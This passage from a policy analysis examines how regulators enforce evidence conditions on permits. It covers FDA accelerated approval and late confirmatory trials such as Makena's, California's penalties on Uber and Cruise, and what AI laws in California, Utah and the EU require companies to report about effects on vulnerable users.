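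Withdrawal is a stronger threat because the loss grows with the product's profits. If the regulator withdraws the product when the study is missing after two years, the company loses the same £300 million that a bad result would cost it. Leaving aside any gain from a good result, the company will finish the study if the chance of withdrawal is above 140/300, or about 47 per cent. In general, the chance of withdrawal for a missing study must exceed the chance of a bad result plus the study's cost as a share of the profit at stake. This threshold is about 17 per cent for a company that expects a bad result with 10 per cent probability, and about 97 per cent for one that is 90 per cent sure of a bad result. Weak enforcement therefore gets studies mainly from companies whose products work, so q, the chance of getting and acting on a study, has to be estimated for bad products alone.

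Threats fail for a different reason when a product earns little. If only £30 million is at stake, finishing the study costs the company £20 million plus 0.4 × £30 million, or £32 million, which is more than it would lose by giving up the product. Someone else has to pay for the study, or the regulator has to accept a cheaper one.

These calculations assume that the regulator acts on bad results. If it never did, finishing the study would cost the company only the £20 million spent on running it. Even a fairly weak threat would then be enough to get the study completed, but the results would not protect anyone.

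### Late studies

Accelerated approval, the American route for selling a drug on early signs of benefit, has operated under these incentives for three decades. The FDA's drug centre approved 307 drugs this way between 1992 and 2023, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025), a review by the health department's inspector general. The route has helped patients. A paper for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of drugs, cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026).

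The studies meant to confirm the benefits have often been late. Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 trials that the FDA required for 140 new drug uses granted accelerated approval between January 2012 and July 2021. Companies missed the deadline for 54 per cent of the trials, as Eglovitch reported in *Study* (2023). They completed 24 of the late trials, a median of 1.8 years after the due date. Among trials for uses other than cancer, 93 per cent were late. The researchers found that companies faced few consequences.

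Research described in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) found that a quarter of cancer drugs with accelerated approval showed low clinical benefit in their confirmatory trials, after more than three years on the market. The researchers thought a long delay should count as an early warning of limited benefit. This fits the calculation above, in which companies that expect bad results gain the most from stalling. But detecting a small effect also takes a larger and longer trial, so some of these delays may be innocent.

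The lymphoma drug Folotyn shows how delaying a trial can lead to further delays. It received accelerated approval in 2009, before its confirmatory trials had begun. Doctors began using it as part of standard care, which made it harder to recruit patients for a trial, and its maker never settled the dose to test in combination with other drugs. Another company took over the drug in 2019. Kaltenboeck and colleagues expect the new trial to finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

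Most overdue trials are much less late than that. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 trials that were still unfinished in January 2026 after passing their original due dates. The median delay was about 4.6 months, seven trials were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. The number of Americans eligible for each drug ranged from about 334 people with synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, to between 33,700 and 36,500 with a type of lung cancer. They gave no total for all the drugs, and many eligible patients will not have taken the drug. Their count also leaves out trials that missed a deadline but were finished by January.

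Late studies are expensive for whoever pays for the drugs. In an earlier report, the inspector general found that Medicare and Medicaid, another public insurance programme, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue. Some of those drugs will have worked, so not all of the money was wasted.

The 2025 review by HHS OIG examined the approvals of 24 drugs and found that the FDA's handling of three raised concerns: aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease, and Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers. For two of them, it had relied on analyses that were not in the company's original plan. By January 2025, two of the three were off the market and the confirmatory trial of the third was late. The inspectors had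 picked ten of the 24 drugs after people they interviewed raised concerns about them, so three in 24 cannot be used to estimate how often approvals have such problems.

The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA specify when a new internal council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

### Studies that measure another surrogate

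A study can meet its deadline and still not answer the question. A review of cancer drugs covered 129 accelerated approvals, each for one use of one drug. The FDA had converted 48 of them to regular approval. Only 40 per cent of those conversions were based on evidence that patients lived longer, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Another 44 per cent were based on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and 14 per cent on tumour shrinkage. The FDA converted the one remaining approval (2 per cent) despite negative trials.

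In most of these cases, the FDA allowed a drug onto the market based on one surrogate endpoint and confirmed it using another, or the same one again. One such endpoint, progression-free survival, can mislead when the treatment itself is dangerous. The FDA used it to give Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, but later trials found no gain in overall survival, partly because more patients died from the treatment.

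There is a reasonable case for using progression-free survival, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes any difference in overall survival harder to see. The measure predicts overall survival better in some cancers than in others. A regulator could accept it where earlier trials have shown a close link, if the permit names it as the confirmatory outcome from the start. The regulator should avoid accepting it just because the overall survival results have not arrived. Cliff, one of the review's researchers, pointed out in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, since further trials then become harder to enforce and the drug harder to withdraw.

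### Bad results that change little

A product can stay on sale even after its required study finishes and finds no benefit. Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, received accelerated approval in 2016. By 2024 its confirmatory trial had failed to show fewer deaths or liver transplants, and the FDA's advisers voted that the evidence did not support full approval. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025 the FDA identified further safety problems, and the company withdrew Ocaliva at the agency's request. The FDA had some reason to hesitate, because patients on the drug did better than untreated patients in a comparison based on ordinary medical records, although the approval had required a trial because such comparisons can mislead.

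Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is a more troubling case because its patients are children. Duchenne is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and children on a placebo improved by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA nevertheless gave the therapy full approval for patients who could walk and extended its accelerated approval to those who could not. Parents and patient groups had argued that some secondary results, such as the time a child takes to stand up, mattered to them. They may well be right that these results matter, but the researchers had not designed the trial to test them.

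Several patients then died of acute liver failure. The FDA demanded that the company stop shipping Elevidys but did not use its withdrawal procedure. Parents protested, and the FDA allowed treatment to resume for patients who can walk. Since Elevidys is a one-time treatment, ending its approval could protect only children who had not yet received it.

Withdrawing approval doesn't necessarily end use. Doctors can still prescribe a cancer drug for a use that has lost approval if the drug remains approved for others. Mooghali, Mitchell and colleagues noted that the main American cancer guidelines sometimes recommend a use after its confirmatory trial has failed and its approval has been withdrawn. Medicare, which takes account of those guidelines, spent an estimated $224 million between 2017 and 2019 on uses of ten cancer drugs that lost accelerated approval.

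### Makena

The confirmatory trial for the drug Makena was late, and its bad result took years to have any effect. The FDA approved Makena for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth prematurely. An early trial had found fewer premature births among women who received the drug, but it was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial was meant to settle that. The dates below come from Brennan (2019), in *Makena Withdrawal?*, and Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*.

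| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | The confirmatory trial begins |
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| October 2018 | The last participant makes her final visit |
| March 2019 | The maker announces that the trial found no significant benefit |
| October 2019 | Advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the maker requests a hearing |
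| August 2021 | The FDA agrees to hold the hearing |
| October 2022 | Advisers vote 15 to 0 that the trial did not confirm a benefit |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

The trial took nine years and enrolled more than 1,700 women, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. Recruitment in the United States may have suffered because women there could already get the drug. The FDA first expected results from its two required studies in 2016 and 2018, then extended both dates by two years. Amag, which bought Makena for $675 million in 2014, sold about $973 million worth of it between 2015 and 2017. Amag therefore had little financial reason to hurry the trial, though this doesn't prove that it slowed the trial down.

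After the result, the FDA took another four years to reach a decision: 19 months to propose withdrawal, two years to hold the hearing and six months to rule. Some of the early hesitation is understandable. Five of the six practising obstetricians on the 2019 panel voted to keep Makena on sale and gather more data, because they had no approved alternative to offer.

Covis, which had acquired Amag, argued that the women in the confirmatory trial were at lower risk than those in the early trial. It also presented a new analysis of 294 women, using an outcome it had not chosen in advance. The FDA's drug centre answered that this outcome counted a stillbirth or miscarriage the same as a live birth. When the centre applied a similar analysis to the early trial, it didn't find the same pattern. It also found no benefit in any subgroup named in the study plan. At the hearing, only one of 15 advisers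 thought the evidence showed that Makena prevented premature birth.

In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA ended approval immediately in April, though it acknowledged that some supplies had already been distributed. BioCentury (2023) reported that Makena had earned more than $1.5 billion over 12 years. Its possible side effects included blood clots and depression, so women had taken risks for a benefit that did not appear in the larger trial.

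This was the first time the FDA had formally forced such a drug off the market, according to Fortune (2023). In 2011 the agency had ended Avastin's approval for breast cancer over its maker's objections, but Avastin remained on sale for other cancers.

### The 2022 reform

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their trials every six months instead of every year, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug. It must still give the company notice, reasons and a chance to appeal, and let the public comment.

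In later guidance, the FDA said it considers a trial under way if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards that date and has begun to enrol patients. This is a better test than a start date alone, since Makena's trial began 15 months before approval but finished almost eight years after it.

The evidence on whether the reform works is encouraging but limited. The FDA withdrew Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, seven months after proposing to do so, compared with 30 months for Makena. But under the old rules, the FDA took only 11 months to end Avastin's breast cancer approval, so Makena may have been unusually slow. Manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that starting trials before approval helps with recruitment, and their view is persuasive because they bear the burden of the requirement.

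Withdrawals have become more frequent, with six cancer approvals ended between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since, but the FDA had begun to review old approvals before the new law passed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024, and the time to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years. Most of the later period came before the reform. If the analysts grouped drugs by the year of accelerated approval, the later figures are also too low, because a drug approved in 2021 can't yet have taken ten years to reach a decision. The review of 129 approvals found a similar fall in the time to withdrawal, but the time to full approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

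Withdrawals have continued. Tazverik lost its approvals for a sarcoma and a lymphoma in June 2026 after its confirmatory trial revealed a safety problem, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company. Judging the reform fairly requires results from trials of drugs approved since 2023, and many of those trials are still running.

The main objection is that requiring the confirmatory trial first may keep some drugs for rare diseases from reaching patients, because the small companies that often develop them rely on early sales to pay for the trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles of boys. It had planned to fund its trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. When the FDA rejected an earlier application, the company laid off 30 per cent of its staff. The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in September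 2025 and required trial enrolment to begin in early 2026.

Fewer than 150 people in the United States have Barth syndrome. Even if 150 joined a trial, with 75 in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 38 to 62 per cent in the share of patients who improve. Having so few patients is a good reason to ask for a different kind of study, perhaps one that follows every patient and compares them with earlier records. It is also a reason for public funding, since profits from so few patients may not cover the cost. It is a much weaker reason to let a company miss a deadline it agreed to, because the number of patients was known when it agreed.

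### Yearly renewal in Europe

In the European Union, a conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year and lapses if the company does not apply to renew it. The company must apply every year until it has supplied the missing evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues give the European term as five years, but that is the initial term of an ordinary authorisation. In the United States, an accelerated approval continues until someone ends it, so the drug stays on sale if the regulator does nothing.

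Yearly renewal also lets the regulator ask why recruitment is slow and change the conditions. But the regulator usually has no new results to judge. If a trial takes five years, the regulator can base the first four renewals only on whether it is progressing, and refusing one would deprive patients of a drug that may work. After several routine renewals, companies may reasonably stop taking the possibility of refusal seriously.

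### Uber and Cruise

Companies can withhold evidence as well as delay it, and California has penalised two transport companies for withholding it. In December 2019 Uber published a safety report that listed 5,981 claims of sexual assault and harassment across the United States in 2017 and 2018. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then ordered Uber to say who had written the report and to describe every such incident in California over three years, including the date, place, circumstances and witnesses.

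Uber refused to supply most of this. It argued that publishing the details would expose victims to their attackers and to public scrutiny, that unexpected contact from investigators could traumatise them again, and that other victims might stop reporting assaults. In January 2020 the judge allowed Uber to file the sensitive details under seal, so only the regulator would see them. Uber still refused, although it disclosed that it had received 1,243 reports in California.

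In December 2020 the judge proposed fining Uber $59,085,000 and suspending its permits if it did not pay and comply. The CPUC reasoned in that decision that its interest in passengers' safety outweighed the privacy claims, and that Uber could not decide for itself which orders to obey. Uber and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (RAINN), a victims' organisation, appealed. After months of mediation they reached a settlement with CPUC staff, which the commissioners approved in December 2021 (CPUC, *Decision Adopting the Settlement Agreement*, 2021).

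Under the settlement, Uber paid a fine of $150,000, about 0.25% of the proposed penalty. It also paid $9 million for safety work, including $5 million for the state's fund for victims of violence. According to the CPUC (2021), Uber agreed to supply the data with a code in place of each victim's name, and to let victims choose whether to share more information.

Privacy was a strong reason to withhold names but a weak one to withhold dates and places. Filing under seal would have prevented publication but not an unwanted call from an investigator, which is presumably why RAINN continued to object. The codes addressed most of the privacy concern, and the judge had already suggested them in the proposed penalty. If the CPUC had offered them in its first order, it could have had the data much sooner, or at least learned whether privacy was Uber's real reason for refusing. An evidence condition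 about vulnerable users should therefore state from the start how the permit holder must disguise people's identities.

Cruise's case concerned a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in which one of its driverless cars dragged a woman about 20 feet after failing to detect that she was trapped underneath. Cruise didn't give the CPUC the full details for 15 days. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless cars from the state's roads on 24 October because the company had not cooperated with the investigation, according to The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*.

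The CPUC's penalty took much longer and was much smaller. Its order to Cruise cited the 2020 decision that also requires the quarterly reports. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, and the judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and the commissioners accepted it in June 2024. According to Claims Journal (2024), this was the maximum the CPUC could impose. Cruise's permit to carry passengers remained suspended, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*.

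Cruise paid more to federal authorities, with $1.5 million going to the road safety regulator (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*) and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case (Lee, 2024, *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident*). The suspension probably hurt it far more than all three payments, because a company can't charge fares for cars it isn't allowed to run. At $7,500 a day, withholding evidence for a year would cost about $2.7 million. The CPUC's criteria for setting fines treat reporting violations as severe and take account of a company's resources, but neither principle helps much when the law caps the amount so low.

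### A ladder of sanctions

A regulator whose only serious sanction is withdrawal will often do nothing, since withdrawal also hurts people who rely on the product. It needs smaller sanctions that it would be willing to use, such as the new American fines for late studies in children. Without them, enforcement can come late, as it did with the breast implant studies, where the FDA first threatened withdrawal in the ninth year.

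| Sanction | When to use it | What makes it credible |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | The holder misses a milestone, such as the start of recruitment | The notice appears automatically, with the holder's explanation |
| Daily fine | A report or set of data is late | The amount rises with the product's revenue |
| Freeze on new users, areas or uses | The study is well behind schedule | The holder wants to grow, and the regulator can check whether it has |
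| Suspension | The holder conceals facts, or a possible harm needs urgent investigation | Existing users have an alternative, and the permit states what would end the suspension |
| Expiry | The study is missing on the final date | The regulator can grant only a short extension, for published reasons |
| Withdrawal | The result meets the permit's definition of failure | The appeal has a timetable, and someone has planned for people who depend on the product |

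Regulators should use freezes on expansion more often than they do. A freeze costs the permit holder future profits but takes nothing from people who already use the product. For example, a robotaxi company could be barred from entering new cities until it supplies its figures on wheelchair users. But a freeze is little threat to a company that has already reached most of its market, so the regulator should have it ready early.

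Automatic expiry has the greatest effect on the calculation at the start of this section. If a missing study is certain to end the permit, the company in the example will finish the study even if it thinks a bad result is 90 per cent likely. If it expects the regulator to grant an extension half the time, it will finish only if it thinks the chance of a bad result is below about 43 per cent. Extensions for honest difficulties are reasonable, but a regulator that grants them freely loses most of the benefit of expiry.

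Several people whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed worried that automatic expiry would take away the FDA's discretion. For example, expiry might have removed Folotyn, a drug that doctors had come to rely on. A permit could avoid this by letting existing patients continue and accepting new ones only in a trial. The interviewees also worried about staffing, because the FDA has lost many employees and a full review of each drug takes time. Expiry saves work when a company doesn't apply for renewal, but a regulator with too few reviewers will be tempted to approve every application it receives.

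Germany's health app directory shows that a regulator can enforce a final date, but that a court can put a product back on the list while its maker sues. A law that creates automatic expiry should therefore specify whether the product can stay on sale during an appeal and set a deadline for the court's decision.

If a regulator keeps a product on sale after a result that the permit defined as failure, it should have to publish its reasons. When it ends the permit of a product that is useless but not harmful, it can reward prompt reporting by giving the company time for an orderly closure. In the example, six more months of sales would be worth £50 million to the company. That would reduce the expected cost of finishing the study from £140 million to £120 million, and the chance of withdrawal needed to make the company finish from 47 to 40 per cent. If the study finds serious harm, sales should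 stop at once.

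## What current AI rules already require

Most AI services need no permit, so regulators have none to freeze or withdraw when evidence about vulnerable users is missing. Several laws still require some companies to collect or share data on how their AI affects people. California's 2025 law SB 243 requires this of companies that run companion chatbots. Utah relaxes its rules for particular AI services in return for monthly reports. The FDA authorises medical devices that use AI. In the European Union, the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. The table compares these laws with the six parts of a conditional permit.

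| Part of a permit | California's SB 243 | Utah's agreements | FDA device rules | EU AI Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Nobody | Companies that want relief from a state rule | Makers of software meant to diagnose or treat illness | Almost nobody, since most makers check their own compliance | Nobody |
| Users the evidence must cover | People who express suicidal thoughts | All users of the service together | Patients the device is meant for | All those affected, with attention to children and other vulnerable groups | Whomever the researcher studies |
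| Question | How many crisis referrals did the operator issue? | How often do physicians agree with the AI? | Is the device safe and effective for its stated use? | Does the system still comply with the Act? | Any question about a systemic risk, such as harm to children |
| Deadline | Yearly from July 2027 | Usually monthly | Before sale, with later studies if the FDA orders them | Throughout use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None until a researcher applies |
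| What the public sees | Data from the reports | The agreements and some summaries | A summary of the evidence, and reports of injuries and faults | Little of the monitoring data | Researchers' results, and the platforms' risk and audit reports |
| If evidence is late or bad | Injured users can sue | The office can hold the service at its current stage or end the agreement | Recall or withdrawal | Fines, or an order to correct or withdraw the system | Fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |

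Utah's scheme comes closest to a conditional permit. Permission expires on a fixed date, and a company gains more freedom to operate by reporting good results.

### Crisis referrals in California

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, such as Replika and Character.AI. From 1 July 2027, their operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they must report their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and the number of times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, so the first reports will cover 2026. The reports can't contain personal information, and the law (California Legislature, *CA SB243*) requires the office to post data from them online.

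The number of crisis-line referrals is easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations with one chatbot and 40,000 with another, and each chatbot refers users to a crisis line in 8,000 of those conversations. The first chatbot missed 2,000 conversations and the second missed 32,000, but their operators report the same figure. A rise from one year to the next could mean more users, more distress or better detection. The figure also measures only what the operator did, not whether users called the crisis line or felt any better.

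According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the July 2025 version of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them, and to undergo regular third-party audits. The reporting duty as enacted includes neither requirement. The final law does require operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, so they should already have much of the missing denominator. Publishing it would add little work, though an operator that expects bad publicity from a high count might then choose a less sensitive method.

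Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that operators must also publish details of their protocols on their websites. A user injured because an operator violated SB 243 can sue for damages and an injunction. That remedy suits a case where a chatbot ignored a suicidal teenager much better than one where an operator failed to file a report, which rarely injures anyone in particular. The law gives no regulator the power to suspend a chatbot over the figures its operator reports. In 2026, a California Assembly analysis of another bill still described the reporting duty in the same terms.

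### Testing, monitoring and impact assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that grade exams, screen job applicants or help decide who gets welfare benefits. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products other EU safety laws cover, such as toys. An ordinary companion chatbot isn't on the list unless it does something listed, such as reading emotions from a user's face or voice. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's age or disability in ways likely to cause them significant harm, but this ban doesn't require anyone to check for such harm.

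Article 60 lets a company test a listed high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market. The company must submit a plan to the national authority, and in most cases each participant must give informed consent. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test can last six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more. The company must ensure that people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability are "appropriately protected".

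Article 60 of the EU AI Act does not require a company testing a system to find out how it affects vulnerable people, and the easiest way to protect them in a short test is to leave them out. The company must tell the authority the final outcome of the test, but the public can see the test's entry in the EU database only if the company consents. A company could test a system for six months without any disabled participants, and if it withheld consent, disabled people who later had to use the system would have no way of knowing.

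Once a high-risk system is on sale, Article 72 requires its maker to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as people use it, to check that it still complies with the Act. The maker's risk assessment must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A maker of exam-grading software could combine these duties by tracking the software's errors for dyslexic pupils. But the Act doesn't require it to report those errors separately, name a comparator or publish the results. The maker must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days, though a grade slightly lower than a pupil deserved is unlikely to count as one.

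Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess its impact on people's rights before they start using it. A state school using grading software would have to describe which pupils the software is likely to affect, what harm it could do them and how staff would respond. The school must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if circumstances change. Because the assessment is a forecast, the school can complete it without counting how many pupils the software graded wrongly.

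Under the Act, authorities can order a maker to correct or withdraw a system. They can also fine it for breaking these duties, up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is more. But for most listed uses the maker certifies its own system, so no regulator has to judge the first year's evidence for the system to stay on sale.

### Researchers' access to platform data

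The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to children and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. An independent auditor checks their compliance, and they publish versions of the risk assessments and audits.

Unlike the other laws, Article 40 lets researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. If the regulator approves, the platform must supply the data. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A team could use the procedure to study, for example, whether a platform recommends more dieting videos to teenagers who have already watched several.

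Under this arrangement, the platform doesn't control the research question or the publication of results. But evidence appears only if a researcher thinks of the question, finds funding and gets the application approved. Researchers can also study only data the platform already has, and Article 40 doesn't require it to start asking users whether they are disabled. A platform may ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and even a sound objection can cause delay.

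Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can keep operating whatever researchers find, but it can be fined for refusing them access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine, or if it is part of a service with that status. Smaller companion apps are outside Article 40, even if most of their users are lonely teenagers.

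### The record of AI medical devices

Medical devices are the only AI products that already need authorisation, so their record is the best available test of what authorisation achieves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised over 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The paper rates the FDA's accountability as strong because the agency reviews evidence before sale, keeps a public database of adverse events, and can order recalls or withdraw authorisation.

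Evidence from use is much scarcer. In a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only about 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan. Companies may monitor their products without a formal plan, but outsiders then can't tell what the companies promised to look for. The FDA's adverse event database doesn't make up for missing plans, because it relies on someone noticing a fault and doesn't record how much each tool is used, so it can't show how common faults are.

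The public evidence gathered before devices go on sale also has gaps. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the summaries that the FDA published for AI devices cleared from 2021 to 2025. The researchers looked for evidence on six principles, including fairness (defined to include results for subgroups of patients) and traceability (which includes logging and continuous evaluation). They screened 1,105 summaries and excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence. Of the 519 they studied closely, 25 per cent had evidence on fairness, 8.3 per cent had evidence on traceability, and 24.7 per cent had none on any principle.

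These percentages make the devices look better because they leave out the 586 excluded summaries. If those also count as having no evidence, 714 of the 1,105 summaries (65 per cent) had none, and only about 12 per cent had evidence on fairness. Among the 519 included summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8 per cent in 2021 to 33.5 per cent in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2 to 16.2 per cent. Salih and colleagues stress that they assessed public summaries, not the devices or the full files that companies gave the FDA. A device may therefore work well for old people even if its summary doesn't mention them.

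An older person's doctor would find little relevant information, though. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 devices, in which 81.6 per cent of the public reports gave no information on age and 99.1 per cent gave none on patients' social and economic circumstances. The FDA could fix much of this by requiring each summary to include a standard table of results by age, sex and disability. For small groups, the table would at least show how few people the company had tested.

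The EU's medical device law requires companies to monitor devices after sale, as Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Component Testing*, whereas the FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft. The FDA has finished its guidance on planned changes, which lets a company get approval in advance for specified updates to its AI. A software permit could allow the same, provided the company also specifies in its plan how it will check each update's effect on vulnerable users.

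### Generative AI for mental health at the FDA

Among the devices the FDA had authorised, Rost found none based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. An app that claims to treat depression is a medical device and generally needs authorisation, but one that promises only to improve general wellbeing usually doesn't. If two companies offer nearly the same conversations to equally depressed people, the FDA will ask for evidence only from the one that claims to treat them. This gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. Similarly, London's robotaxis fall outside Britain's reporting duty because they have a driver.

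In November 2025 the FDA asked outside advisers about hypothetical therapy chatbots, including what would change if the users were children. A month later it announced a pilot, TEMPO, that resembles a conditional permit. The FDA said it would choose about ten makers of digital health devices in each of four areas of medicine, including behavioural health. The chosen makers could offer their devices to certain Medicare patients without first meeting some of the usual requirements, as long as they collected and reported data on how the devices performed.

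TEMPO is unusual because its evidence would come from Medicare's older and disabled patients, who are often missing from trials. It works alongside a Medicare scheme that pays providers according to whether patients reach health targets, rather than how much care they provide. The outcome figures would still need a comparator, and paying by results gives providers a reason to pick patients who are likely to improve.

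### How Utah's agreements work

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company's AI service if the agency responsible for that rule agrees. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The office must audit the service regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Texas has a similar scheme that gives participants legal protection and limited access to the market, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*.

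In December 2024, Utah's artificial intelligence office signed an agreement with ElizaChat, which makes an app meant to improve teenagers' mental wellbeing. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes a duty to refer severe cases to trusted adults and a 30-day period to correct the problem if the app provides therapy that requires a licence. These safeguards are sensible, but they can't show whether using the app makes teenagers feel better.

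The agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, is better documented. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A physician had to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would check renewals afterwards, and from then on they would review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The company reports monthly on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm to health that it becomes aware of.

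In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9 per cent, about 6.5 per cent of all cases, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who thought it was too cautious in 31 per cent of them.

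A physician's agreement with the AI is a surrogate endpoint for patient outcomes. The physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, it and the physician could make the same mistake. The Doctronic agreement mentions a yearly review of "clinical outcomes" but doesn't specify which outcomes or how the company should learn of them. For example, a patient who faints from too high a dose and goes to hospital may never tell Doctronic.

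The Doctronic agreement also listed the rate of agreement as a benchmark but set no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion, which covers some psychiatric medicines, requires Legion's AI to match clinicians in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If the two companies count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall well short.

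Even a strict pass mark can hide errors in a small group. Legion's AI passes the first stage with up to four disagreements in 250 requests. If ten of those requests come from people with kidney disease, the AI could be wrong about four of the ten and still pass. The office has partly addressed this problem. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. A similar rule could apply to groups of patients.

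### What Utah doesn't ask

Utah has good reason to examine results by patient group, given the medicines on Doctronic's list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The original list also had two dementia drugs, whose users may struggle to answer an AI's questions accurately, and lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can injure a fetus. But the agreement doesn't require separate figures for older, disabled or pregnant patients.

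After about three months, the state office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it and the company had agreed to start with core safety figures and add effects on particular groups of patients later. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Starting with safety is reasonable, but the 12-month agreement may end before the effects on particular groups are known.

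The timetable makes this worse because the office had to decide on any extension before the agreement ended, but Doctronic's final report wasn't due until 30 days afterwards. The company had to request an extension at least 30 days before the end date. The monthly reports reduce the problem by giving the office some information before it decides. It is unclear whether the office has extended the agreement, whose first term ended in October 2026.

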